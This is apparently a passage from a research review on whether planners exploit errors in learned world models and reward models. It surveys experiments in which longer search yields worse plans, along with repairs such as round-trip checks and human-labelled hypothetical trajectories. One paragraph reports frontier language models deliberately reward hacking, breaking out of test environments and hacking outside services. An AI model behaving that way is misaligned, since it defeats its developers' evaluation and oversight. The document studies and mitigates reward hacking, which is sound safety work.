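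Critics also say that the argument hides the problem by leaving out the programmer. An agent trained to make diamonds has its own learned idea of what counts as one. If it runs a fleet of diamond factories, even a 0.001% gain in efficiency matters a lot, so it has reason to ask how much impurity a diamond can contain. The agent would see its answer as a clever improvement, while its programmer might see a loophole. Supporters reply that such small differences are harmless, because a person obsessed with pink diamonds and a person obsessed with white ones would both end up making diamonds.

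### "Could exploit" or "will exploit"

An online debate tested the motivation argument with a hypothetical fake diamond that costs far less to make than a real one and gets the same value from the agent's value function. The debaters disagreed about whether an intelligent agent would make the fakes.

Supporters said the agent would not turn to fake diamonds, because fakes come from a different process and nobody makes one by accident while making a real diamond. During training, the agent was rewarded for steps that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology, so it tends to consider those steps. If it looks for more information about diamonds, most of what it finds will be about real ones. Another worry was that human labels correct the value function but never penalize the habit of trying odd plans. Supporters replied that this habit gains nothing on balance while the habits that produce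 real diamonds keep getting stronger, so its influence on the agent's decisions shrinks.

Critics answered that a capable agent does more than repeat what worked. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to earn money can also think of printing counterfeit money. Because fake diamonds are so easy to make, a plan to make them would score many times higher than any plan to make real ones, and an agent that compares plans by score would choose it as soon as it considered it. The agent might have learned not to consider such plans, but the critics saw no reason to expect that habit to carry over to new situations any better than the value function does.

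Supporters accept that the agent could exploit flaws in its value function but deny that it will, because it could direct its effort in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with those flaws. Critics argue that searching for high scores already directs the agent toward any flaw that inflates the score.

They did agree that an agent needs a score that is accurate for every possible future if it samples futures with probability proportional to $\exp(U/T)$, where $U$ is its score for a future and $T$ is a small constant. Otherwise, a single wildly overrated future would dominate the sampling. MPPI weights its plans the same way, but only among the few hundred or thousand it has sampled.

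Supporters therefore rely on the source of the candidates. Suppose a generator trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 images, and a face classifier selects the five it scores highest. Supporters would expect all five to show faces, even if the classifier has serious flaws, because the generator hardly ever produces images that would fool it. The critics largely agreed about this case. They said that picking one image out of 10,000 amounts to about 13 bits of selection, which is safe as long as it takes more than 13 bits to make the generator produce a fooling image. They accepted that the number of bits required might be very large.

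### Which agents the motivation argument covers

The motivation argument can hold only for agents whose planning is learned, so it does not apply to PlaNet. PlaNet's cross-entropy search optimizes only the predicted reward and never checks whether a high score is believable. Training cannot teach it to avoid suspicious plans, because the developers wrote the search procedure. TD-MPC2 differs only slightly, in that a learned policy proposes a few of its candidate plans.

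MuZero falls in between. Its developers wrote the search rule, but the prior that guides the search is learned from earlier searches. If the value network overrates a line of play, the search visits it more often and the prior shifts towards it. Once lost games lower the value, later searches visit the line less and the prior shifts back. So correcting the value network also changes which lines the planner tends to search, contrary to what critics feared, although the search rule stays the same.

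Dreamer's policy is fully learned, but the motivation argument fits it badly for another reason. Supporters assume that an agent's habits form only in situations it has really been in, so a flaw it has never met can't have shaped them. Critics replied that if a value function overrates blue diamonds, training would push the policy towards blueness, and in a new place with a bucket of blue paint it might start painting diamonds. The risk is greater in Dreamer because the policy trains on imagined rollouts. If the world model predicts an overrated situation, training rewards the policy for reaching it, even if the agent has never been there. These rollouts are short and start from recorded moments, which limits how far they can stray.

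Language models that reason in text before they act are a better match, since they learn how to plan. For them, the argument assumes that training never rewarded looking for loopholes. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that agents used to find exploits by accident, while recent language models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and deliberately act to get a high score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reports that some frontier models have learned that it is generally a good strategy to break out of a test environment, work with other models and hack outside services that might hold the answers. It describes this as successful optimization of a badly specified reward. These models exploited flaws in how developers scored them, not errors in their own learned models. Still, the cases weaken the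 assumption, because they suggest that training can teach models a general habit of looking for loopholes.

An experiment on a related idea was more encouraging. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that judges each possible change to itself by its current values. When a reward differs from its prediction by more than a set threshold, the agent trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current reward model and value function, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well.

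The researchers tested this on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a built-in way to collect unearned reward. In one, a robot arm got a one-off bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Ordinary learning methods exploited these flaws. The new agent avoided them and did about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward.

Before it met the flawed rewards, though, the agent needed to learn from data that contained no exploits. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions with the exploit removed. In one grid world, stepping on a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked only when the scores came from a world model that tracked the plants' real state. Most of the tests used the true simulator to predict what the two copies would do, so they did not involve errors from a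 learned world model. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's scores are within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both copies, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. This requires accurate scores only for two policies that are a few training steps from the current one, which is much easier than scoring every plan a search might find accurately.

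### Correction by experience

The correction argument does not depend on motives. If the household robot shoves its tray and the cups fall over, replanning may limit the damage. The fall also enters the training data, so the world model should make that mistake less often. A planner that seeks out errors would even help during training, since it would find the flaws that most affect its own behaviour.

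A similar argument holds that a human-trained reward model should become sound after enough rounds of exploits and bad ratings from people, so a less robust one needs more rounds. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan of this kind from the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. In one of their examples, a user asks for help learning Spanish and the reward is the user's exam results. The user's feedback adjusts the reward function over time to "identify and correct any misalignment". The plan depends on people noticing when something is wrong, so an exploit that also fools the user would get a good rating.

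Theory gives some support to learning from the agent's own behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best one. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions for which a policy optimized against the reward model can still do badly, mainly because optimization takes the policy away from the data on which the reward model was tested. Collecting labels on the agent's current behaviour reduces this mismatch. The reward model may still be wrong about everything the agent never tried, however, so good behaviour by one agent doesn't prove that another could safely optimize the same reward model.

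*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* raises the main objection, that a correction comes too late if the first error is catastrophic. The risk depends on how many mistakes the agent needs to make. Suppose the models overrate 1,000 kinds of plan, and each time the agent acts on one there is a 1% chance of irreversible damage. If a correction fixes only the plan that failed, the agent has to make 1,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding such damage is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If each correction also fixes 99 related flaws, the agent has to make only ten mistakes, and its chance of avoiding such damage is about 90%.

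An agent can also miss corrections by avoiding the situations that would provide them. If the models underrate an option, the planner doesn't choose it, so the error isn't corrected.

Most of the evidence for correction comes from settings where mistakes do no lasting harm. MuZero can lose a game of Go and start another, and a simulated robot that falls over can start again. The worst case can't arise in these settings, so success there is weak evidence about how a robot would do in a kitchen with people in it.

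### What the two sides predict

Experiments can test much of this disagreement. If planning exploits errors in the models, then giving a planner more candidates or more rounds, with the models held fixed, should eventually lower the real return while the predicted return keeps rising. If training the agent on its own experience corrects those errors, the gap between the two returns should shrink as training continues, and fixing one flaw should not just lead the planner to another of the same size. Experiments should also be able to measure whether the gap closes more slowly when the reward comes from human judgements.

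The motivation argument is harder to test because it concerns agents more reflective than most that researchers can study in detail. But its claim about where plans come from can be tested. If the claim is right, an already sensible learned policy optimized against a flawed reward model should exploit fewer of the flaws than a search that starts from random actions, at least until optimization has moved the policy far from where it began.

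## Whether longer search gives worse plans

To test whether more search eventually makes plans worse, researchers can hold the world model fixed, vary the amount of search and carry out the plans in a simulator. The cleanest tests give the agent either a known reward formula or a goal, usually an image of the desired end state. These tests don't use a learned reward model, so a plan's score can be too high only if the world model predicts the wrong states.

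### Early evidence

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a small controller entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game in which the player has to survive monsters' fireballs. Their world model drew each next state at random from a predicted distribution, with a temperature setting that controlled how random the draw was. They reported in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) that at a temperature of 0.1, the world model became almost deterministic and the imagined monsters stopped shooting, whatever the agent did. The controller got the perfect score of 2,100 in most imagined games, but it did worse in the real game than a policy that acts at random.

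Raising the temperature helped. The imagined game became harder than the real one and sometimes killed the agent for no visible reason, but controllers that did well in it generally also did better in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out another weakness in their setup. The controller could see the world model's entire internal state, like a player who can read the game's memory. Their experiment varied the world model, not the amount of search, so it is evidence that controllers exploit the model but not that longer search makes the exploitation worse.

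Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, came closer to that question. They described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model" (its world model). Their agent knew the reward formula. In one example, it had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. They trained a world model on data from conventional controllers and optimized the valve settings against it. The optimized plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor behaved quite differently from the prediction, and its pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit.

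Boney and colleagues also compared two planners on standard simulated bodies, one using the cross-entropy method and the other using Adam. Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted reward, then moves all the actions in the direction that raises it. Neither planner exploited the model when balancing a pole on a cart, which takes a single action. Both did on Half-cheetah, a running body with six motors, and Adam did so much more. The researchers suspected that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. Replanning after every step made things worse on Half-cheetah, because each search continued from the previous solution and so gave the same actions more rounds of optimization.

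Their repair was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from stretches of recorded behaviour. If the network changes a planned stretch a lot, the stretch is unlike anything in the data. The planner therefore maximizes

$$G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ is a short window of planned states and actions, $g(x_\tau)$ is the denoised version and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On Half-cheetah, Adam without the penalty drove the simulator into unstable states, and with it averaged a return of 12,796. The cross-entropy method went from 10,955 to 12,967, but the standard deviations were around 3,000, so that gain is uncertain. A planner might exploit the autoencoder's errors too. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because this kind of network learns directly which way leads back to familiar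 data.

### When thirty rounds are worse than eleven

Tian, Wen and Li (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026) varied the length of the search directly, using published world models without retraining them. These included LeWM (LeWorldModel), as well as DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which predict the features that DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, would extract from future frames. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in the next room.

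The planner is the cross-entropy method, run for 30 rounds with 300 action sequences and 30 elites per round. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the world model predicts one state per block. A plan's cost is the distance between its predicted final state and the encoded goal image, so lower is better. After every round, Tian and colleagues took the plan the planner would have returned at that point, executed it in the simulator from the start, and recorded whether it reached the goal. They also calculated the cost of the final image from the simulator. Both costs use the same encoder and formula, so any difference between them comes from the world model.

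On Wall, success peaked at 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after round 11. The drop in success was much smaller on two other tasks with 200 problems each. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% after 30 rounds. In TwoRoom, which also involves walking through a door, it fell from 80% to 77%.

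Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that the plan from an earlier round solves but the final plan does not. They measured this rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The table also shows how often the final plan succeeds with and without the round-trip check, a repair explained in the next part.

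| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Final success | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
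| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
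| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

In Reacher, the agent controls a jointed arm. In PushT, it pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in PointMaze, it steers a ball through a maze. The success figures for MPPI come from a plan sampled at the end of the search, while the adversarial rates come from the mean plan.

Seven of the combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The adversarial rate makes the damage look larger than the drop in success does, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 plans solved it. On Cube, the cross-entropy planner lost 25 of 152 such problems. But no single round had solved all 152, and stopping at the best round would have gained only about 8 problems out of 200. On Wall, stopping at the best round would have gained more, about 25 problems out of 148.

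On Wall, doubling the number of search rounds cut the success rate from 39% to 28%, but tripling the candidates per round raised it to 45%. On Cube, tripling the candidates lowered the success rate from 64% to 59%. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from either kind of extra search on any of the three tasks.

To see why, they executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared predicted with true costs. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44%. As the search narrows, the remaining candidates probably differ less in quality, so their ranking depends more on the model's errors. In Bakshi and Bose's theory, longer search with MPPI starts to give worse plans when the relation between predicted and true results becomes negative. The average relation was still positive at round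 20, though it may have been negative on some of the problems.

### Why adversarial plans are hard to spot

On 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier plan that worked. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time, so the planner can't use that score to detect the failure.

They tried other warning signs and measured how often each rated a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63. These scores fail because the world model predicts realistic endings for bad plans too. On Cube, 95% of the predicted endings were as close to the training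 data as real images are, as were all but one on Wall.

Some adversarial plans use actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range seen in training prevents this. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on Cube from 64% to 61% and on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping. The bad plans there combine ordinary actions in ways whose results the model predicts wrongly.

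The large losses on Wall come from an error in the published data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned from both, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the same planner solved 82% of the problems and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. In a separate comparison on 50 problems, the planner solved 42% after the same fine-tuning on the original positions and 84% after fine-tuning on the corrected ones.

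The most dramatic result therefore depends on a mistake in a dataset, and other world models won't necessarily produce losses that large. But the search found the mistake even though the model's validation loss, its average error on data held back from training, looked normal.

### The round-trip check

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions could produce its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of consecutive recorded states to estimate the actions that led from one to the other. During planning, the network estimates the actions between each pair of consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes a candidate plan if these estimates differ from the planned actions. An image that fools a classifier allows no such check, because there is nothing to compare the classifier's answer with.

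The details matter because the world model predicts only one state for every five actions. Many different sequences of five actions lead to the same state, so nobody could recover the individual actions from the two states. On TwoRoom, a network that tried did no better than guessing the average action, while a network that estimated the sum of the five actions explained 96% of the variation. The check therefore compares only the sums. If $r(a)$ is the average squared difference between the planned and the estimated sums, the new cost is

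$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. The fraction puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$, the only setting, sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty does not have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to be larger for the bad plan than for the good one, by enough to cancel the model's mistaken preference.

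The check raised success on Wall with DINO-WM from 39% to 76% and reduced the adversarial rate to 10%. It did this without the corrected labels and added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. It also outperformed the alternatives that Tian and colleagues tried on Wall, which were stopping the search early (56%), penalizing disagreement among five predictors (61%), and an existing method that compares individual actions (64%). The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, significantly for five of them. The gain on Reacher was only four points, probably because the sum of five joint torques is less informative about where an arm ends up.

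The check did not significantly help any of the six planners that were already sound, and five of them succeeded less often with it. JEPA-WM's success rate on PushT fell from 67% to 52%. The penalty presumably also steers the planner away from good plans when there are few bad ones to avoid.

Replanning makes up for many of these failures. In the published settings for Wall, each search stops after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins, and the agent plans again from wherever it ends up. With two plans, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems and the planner with the check solved 89%. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning. The success rate with replanning can therefore be high even when single searches often end in bad plans, and those bad plans matter most when the agent doesn't get a second try.

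### Planning with gradients

A gradient planner can exploit the same kind of error more directly. *CriticJEPA* (2026) writes the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}} = C_{\text{true}} - \epsilon$. A step that lowers the predicted cost then moves in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\text{true}} + \nabla \epsilon.$$

The first term improves the plan and the second makes the model more optimistic about it. The step depends on how fast $\epsilon$ changes with the actions, which can be fast even where $\epsilon$ is small. In the paper, such a planner ran for 90 steps from 720 situations. The predicted error kept falling and the optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, but the executed results stopped improving. Most of the extra computation was therefore wasted, though the results did not collapse as they did on Wall.

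To isolate the effect of a single decision, Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, replayed the first ten commands of each PushT episode, gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates, and kept every later search at 8. The planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. Extra updates never turned a failure into a success. The two cases lost with more updates were the same scene run with two different world models. In both, the plan with the lower predicted cost failed. The predicted costs were 19.7 for the success and 10.3 for the failure with one model, and 21.7 and 7.5 with the other.

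Only one decision differed, so the extra search must have caused the failures in that scene. But this was one of eight scenes, and Chen lists several possible reasons for the failures besides an inaccurate world model, including a misleading distance measure and later decisions in the episode.

### Where the search starts

An agent that starts its search from a learned policy needs much less search, and may not search far enough to exploit many errors in its learned models. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) adds a planner to TD-MPC2 and related agents. The planner takes five action sequences from the learned policy, improves each with one gradient step, and carries out the first action of the best one. It makes 15 predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's own planner. With a strong policy, it scored higher on average than TD-MPC2's planner.

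Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns over three training runs on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences. They attribute this to the short prediction horizon and to replanning at each step. This is some evidence that planning can be safe, but it covers one task and very little search, and the agent had learned its rewards from the environment's own score. When they varied the settings, a longer horizon or more gradient steps made performance worse in some environments. They suspect that the model is inaccurate beyond the horizon it was trained on.

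The starting point made a large difference on two tasks. Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's five proposals with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps instead of one. The score fell from 531 to 7 on a running humanoid and from 4,348 to 842 on a reaching task, but only from 596 to 554 on the pendulum. A search from a random start may fail to find a way to run, so these results don't prove that the planner exploited the model, but they are consistent with the claim that sensible proposals protect an agent.

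He and colleagues, who found MuZero's world model less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour, also tested how much search the model can support and what the prior policy contributes. They used Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), Lunar Lander and Atari's Breakout. To isolate the world model, they removed the value network and scored positions by playing random moves inside the model. They then compared a search guided by the prior policy with a "free" search that treated all actions as equally likely.

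Free search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the game's real rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior policy, the search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than it did with the real rules. In Breakout, more simulations improved play but never beyond the level of the policy alone. In Cart Pole, the prior policy also kept the search among actions where the model's predictions were more accurate. MuZero's prior therefore both saves computation and limits exposure to the model's errors.

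The Lunar Lander test was hard because the random play ran for up to 128 steps, while the model had been trained to predict only ten steps ahead. He and colleagues also found that, in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. If a model doesn't rate a better policy higher, a deeper search in that model will not find it. So some of the harm from an inaccurate model is that the planner misses better policies, which can happen without it exploiting the model's errors.

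### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Defenders of planning expect experience to correct the errors that a planner exploits. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tested a version of this idea on DINO-WM. The researchers planned with gradients, ran the planned actions in the simulator, added the states the simulator produced to the training data and retrained the model. They call this online world modeling.

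Their other method, adversarial world modeling, needs no simulator. It makes small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_z} \big\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\ a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\right],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the world model and the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have to stay within a fixed size. The table gives the success rates when Adam does the planning.

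| World model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single plan | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Retrained on planned trajectories, single plan | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Retrained on perturbed data, single plan | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| Original, with replanning | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Retrained on planned trajectories, with replanning | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Retrained on perturbed data, with replanning | 92% | 94% | 94% |

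On PushT, the original model made larger errors on planned trajectories than on expert ones. Retraining on planned trajectories reversed this, but success didn't improve. Either the remaining errors still mattered or the failures had some other cause. The retraining was a single round with one pass over the new data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of many rounds.

Training on perturbed data worked much better, but possibly not because it prevents exploitation. The researchers say gradient planning fails both because the search leaves the region where the model is accurate and because the predicted cost is a rugged function of the actions, so gradient steps get stuck. In their plots, the cost is smoother after the adversarial training, which helps gradient steps even if the search never leaves the accurate region. With replanning, the cross-entropy method, which doesn't use gradients,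 gained less from this training: nothing on PushT, 8 points on PointMaze and 12 on Wall.

### What separates the tasks where search hurts

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search failures from scoring failures by taking tasks with a known solution, usually a demonstrator's actions, and scoring that solution with the planner's own cost. In a search failure, the known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, so the planner would have chosen it but never found it. More search might help. In a scoring failure, the planner's failed plan scores at least as well as the known solution, so more search probably won't help.

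On PushT, most failures were search failures, in which the known solution scored better than every candidate the planner found. This happened in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. The models often scored a good plan highest when the candidates included one. When Jia and colleagues added recorded demonstrations to the planner's final candidates, the number of episodes solved rose from 62 to 78 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM.

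Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, gave the opposite result, and the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In one task the model predicted that the planner's actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The cost formula worked when Jia and colleagues applied it to the image the arm actually produced, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before. Applied to the model's prediction of that image, it scored 0.54, close to chance. On new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations without the world model solved 127 of 168, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

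They explain the difference with a version of the optimizer's curse. Suppose each candidate's predicted cost is its real cost plus an error with mean zero and a spread of about $\sigma$, with no heavy tails. Then the plan with the lowest predicted cost among $N$ candidates satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real cost of chosen plan}] \le \text{lowest real cost among the candidates} + 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

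More candidates lower the first term on the right, because one of them may be better, and raise the second. Going from 9,000 to 36,000 candidates increases the second term only from about $8.5\sigma$ to $9.2\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, the extra search is worth it. If $\sigma$ is large, the planner mostly picks whichever plan the model overrates most. The derivation assumes a fixed set of candidates, but the cross-entropy method does not use one, so Jia and colleagues treated the result as a prediction. In their tests, a search four times larger lowered the real cost only where search failures dominated, and the improvement was clear only for DINO-WM.

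The kind of failure depends on the world model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models at lower numerical precision and changed nothing else, search failures turned into scoring failures. Correcting the labels on Wall removed most of the losses with the same planner and the same problems. Wall and TwoRoom both involve walking through a door, yet the cross-entropy planner had an adversarial rate of 52% on Wall with DINO-WM and 7% on TwoRoom with LeWM.

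On PushT, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's search failures into scoring failures. But distant goals cause failures even with a perfect model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead with the real simulator. Its success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. A plan that fails on a long task is therefore not necessarily adversarial. Goal distance can't explain the losses that Tian and colleagues counted, because a plan of the same length had already solved each of those problems.

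Tian and colleagues' finding on Wall and Jia and colleagues' classification of 19 of their 25 failures there as search failures can both be true. Jia and colleagues compared the planner's result with a scripted path through the door, while Tian and colleagues compared it with an earlier plan from the same search. A model can rate the scripted path best, a failing plan second and a less tidy successful plan third. Jia and colleagues caution that a search failure doesn't imply that the model ranked every candidate correctly, or that a larger search would succeed.

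Average accuracy is a poor guide to which group a planner belongs to. Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of LeWM's TwoRoom model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. The adversarial rate itself predicted the benefit of a repair, and measuring it on about 50 separate problems was enough to sort the planners into the same two groups. The measurement requires carrying out the plan from every round, including the bad ones, so it needs a simulator or a place where failures do no harm.

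## What a learned reward adds

Most of the planners that Tian and Jia tested aimed at a goal image and had no reward model to exploit. When the reward is learned too, errors in the world model and the reward model can interact, because the reward model has to score imagined states, some of which could never occur.

### Scoring impossible states

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point per shot and earns 10 for a hit or 20 for a bullseye, and the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a patch of surrounding pixels. A 7 by 7 patch is enough for perfect predictions. With a 7 by 5 patch, the bullet under the target falls outside the patch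 for some pixels, so the model draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

Neither data from the game nor its rules determine what reward the agent should expect for that image. The game never produces the image, so a reward function could give it any value and still be right about every real image. Talvitie suggests 20, because this world model generates this malformed explosion when a bullet hits a bullseye. If another world model generated the same image after a miss, 20 would be wrong.

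Talvitie therefore runs the same actions in the real game and in the world model, side by side. The reward model learns to predict, from each imagined state, the reward that the real game gave at the same step. The remaining error, which Talvitie calls hallucinated reward error, is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat r(\hat z_h,a_h)-r(z_h,a_h)\big|,$$

where $\hat z_h$ is the imagined state and $z_h$ the real one. Talvitie proves that the error in the predicted return is no larger than this sum if the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on the state.

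The sum has no separate term for the world model's error. The earlier three-part split of a plan's error requires every imagined state to have a true reward $r(\hat z_h,a_h)$, which a malformed explosion lacks. But this reward appears with opposite signs in the reward-model and world-model parts, so it cancels when they are added, leaving the difference above. A reward model can therefore compensate for a world model's mistakes, as long as they are consistent.

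Talvitie tested this with a simple planner that imagines 50 random continuations of 20 steps for each available action and takes the action with the best average. With the 7-by-5 patch, planning with the game's exact reward rule failed because the rule detects real explosions, and the imagined ones didn't match. A reward model trained only on real images also did poorly. One trained on imagined images did about as well as planning with a perfect model, if the world model had also been trained on its own imagined states.

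This is good evidence that an accurate reward model can be the wrong one for planning. It is weaker evidence about strong search, because the proof and the planner both average over random action sequences. Talvitie's method also needs the real reward at every step, so if rewards came from human judgements, someone would have to rate what really happened, not only the imagined version.

### Looking for overrated states before acting

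A planner that finds states the reward model overrates is useful if it finds them before the agent acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method built around this idea.

1. The agent acts at random in a training environment, and a world model learns from the record.
2. An ensemble of reward models learns from a few labelled demonstrations to classify each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward.
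3. An optimizer creates four imagined trajectories. One has the highest predicted reward it can find, one has the lowest, one makes the reward models disagree as much as possible, and one is as different as possible from the trajectories already labelled.
4. A user labels each step of these trajectories, the reward models retrain, and the process returns to step 3 until the user is satisfied.
5. The agent plans in the real environment with the world model and the reward models.

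The high-reward trajectories show what the reward models score too highly, and the low-reward ones provide examples of danger that ordinary behaviour seldom produces. Another setting controls how far a trajectory may stray from what is likely under the world model.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, in the final test. The demonstrations showed neutral steps leading up and to the right into the goal, and the reward models extrapolated high reward to states further in that direction. The first high-reward trajectories therefore ended in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent acted on it. In the final test, the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that received labels only for states they had reached in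 the training environment failed 75% of the time.

The test suited ReQueST, because the baselines rarely got near the trap in training. When Reddy and colleagues started the agents in the training corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. The navigation task also used a handwritten rule of motion instead of a learned world model, and each imagined trajectory was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. So the test shows that optimizing against a reward model can reveal its errors, but not whether this still works when the imagined states are wrong.

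ReQueST did use a learned world model in Car Racing, a video game seen from above, and it beat the baselines there too. Freely optimized trajectories were incomprehensible in this game, so the researchers restricted them to sequences that the world model predicted from a real starting state. The low-reward trajectories, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, contributed most to the result. In all these experiments the "user" was a program that knew the correct labels, so they did not test whether people would misjudge strange images.

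### Real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced that program with paid contractors. Their agent saw a 3D arena through a camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward, so the agent could corrupt its reward by bumping into them.

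Twenty contractors explored the arenas for eight hours each, 160 hours in all, and a world model learned from the roughly 10 million frames recorded. Contractors then spent ten hours on "reward sketches". As they watched a 50-frame imagined clip, they drew a curve with the mouse, rating how well the agent was doing in each frame. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Another 200 came from an optimizer that maximized or minimized the predicted reward, as in ReQueST.

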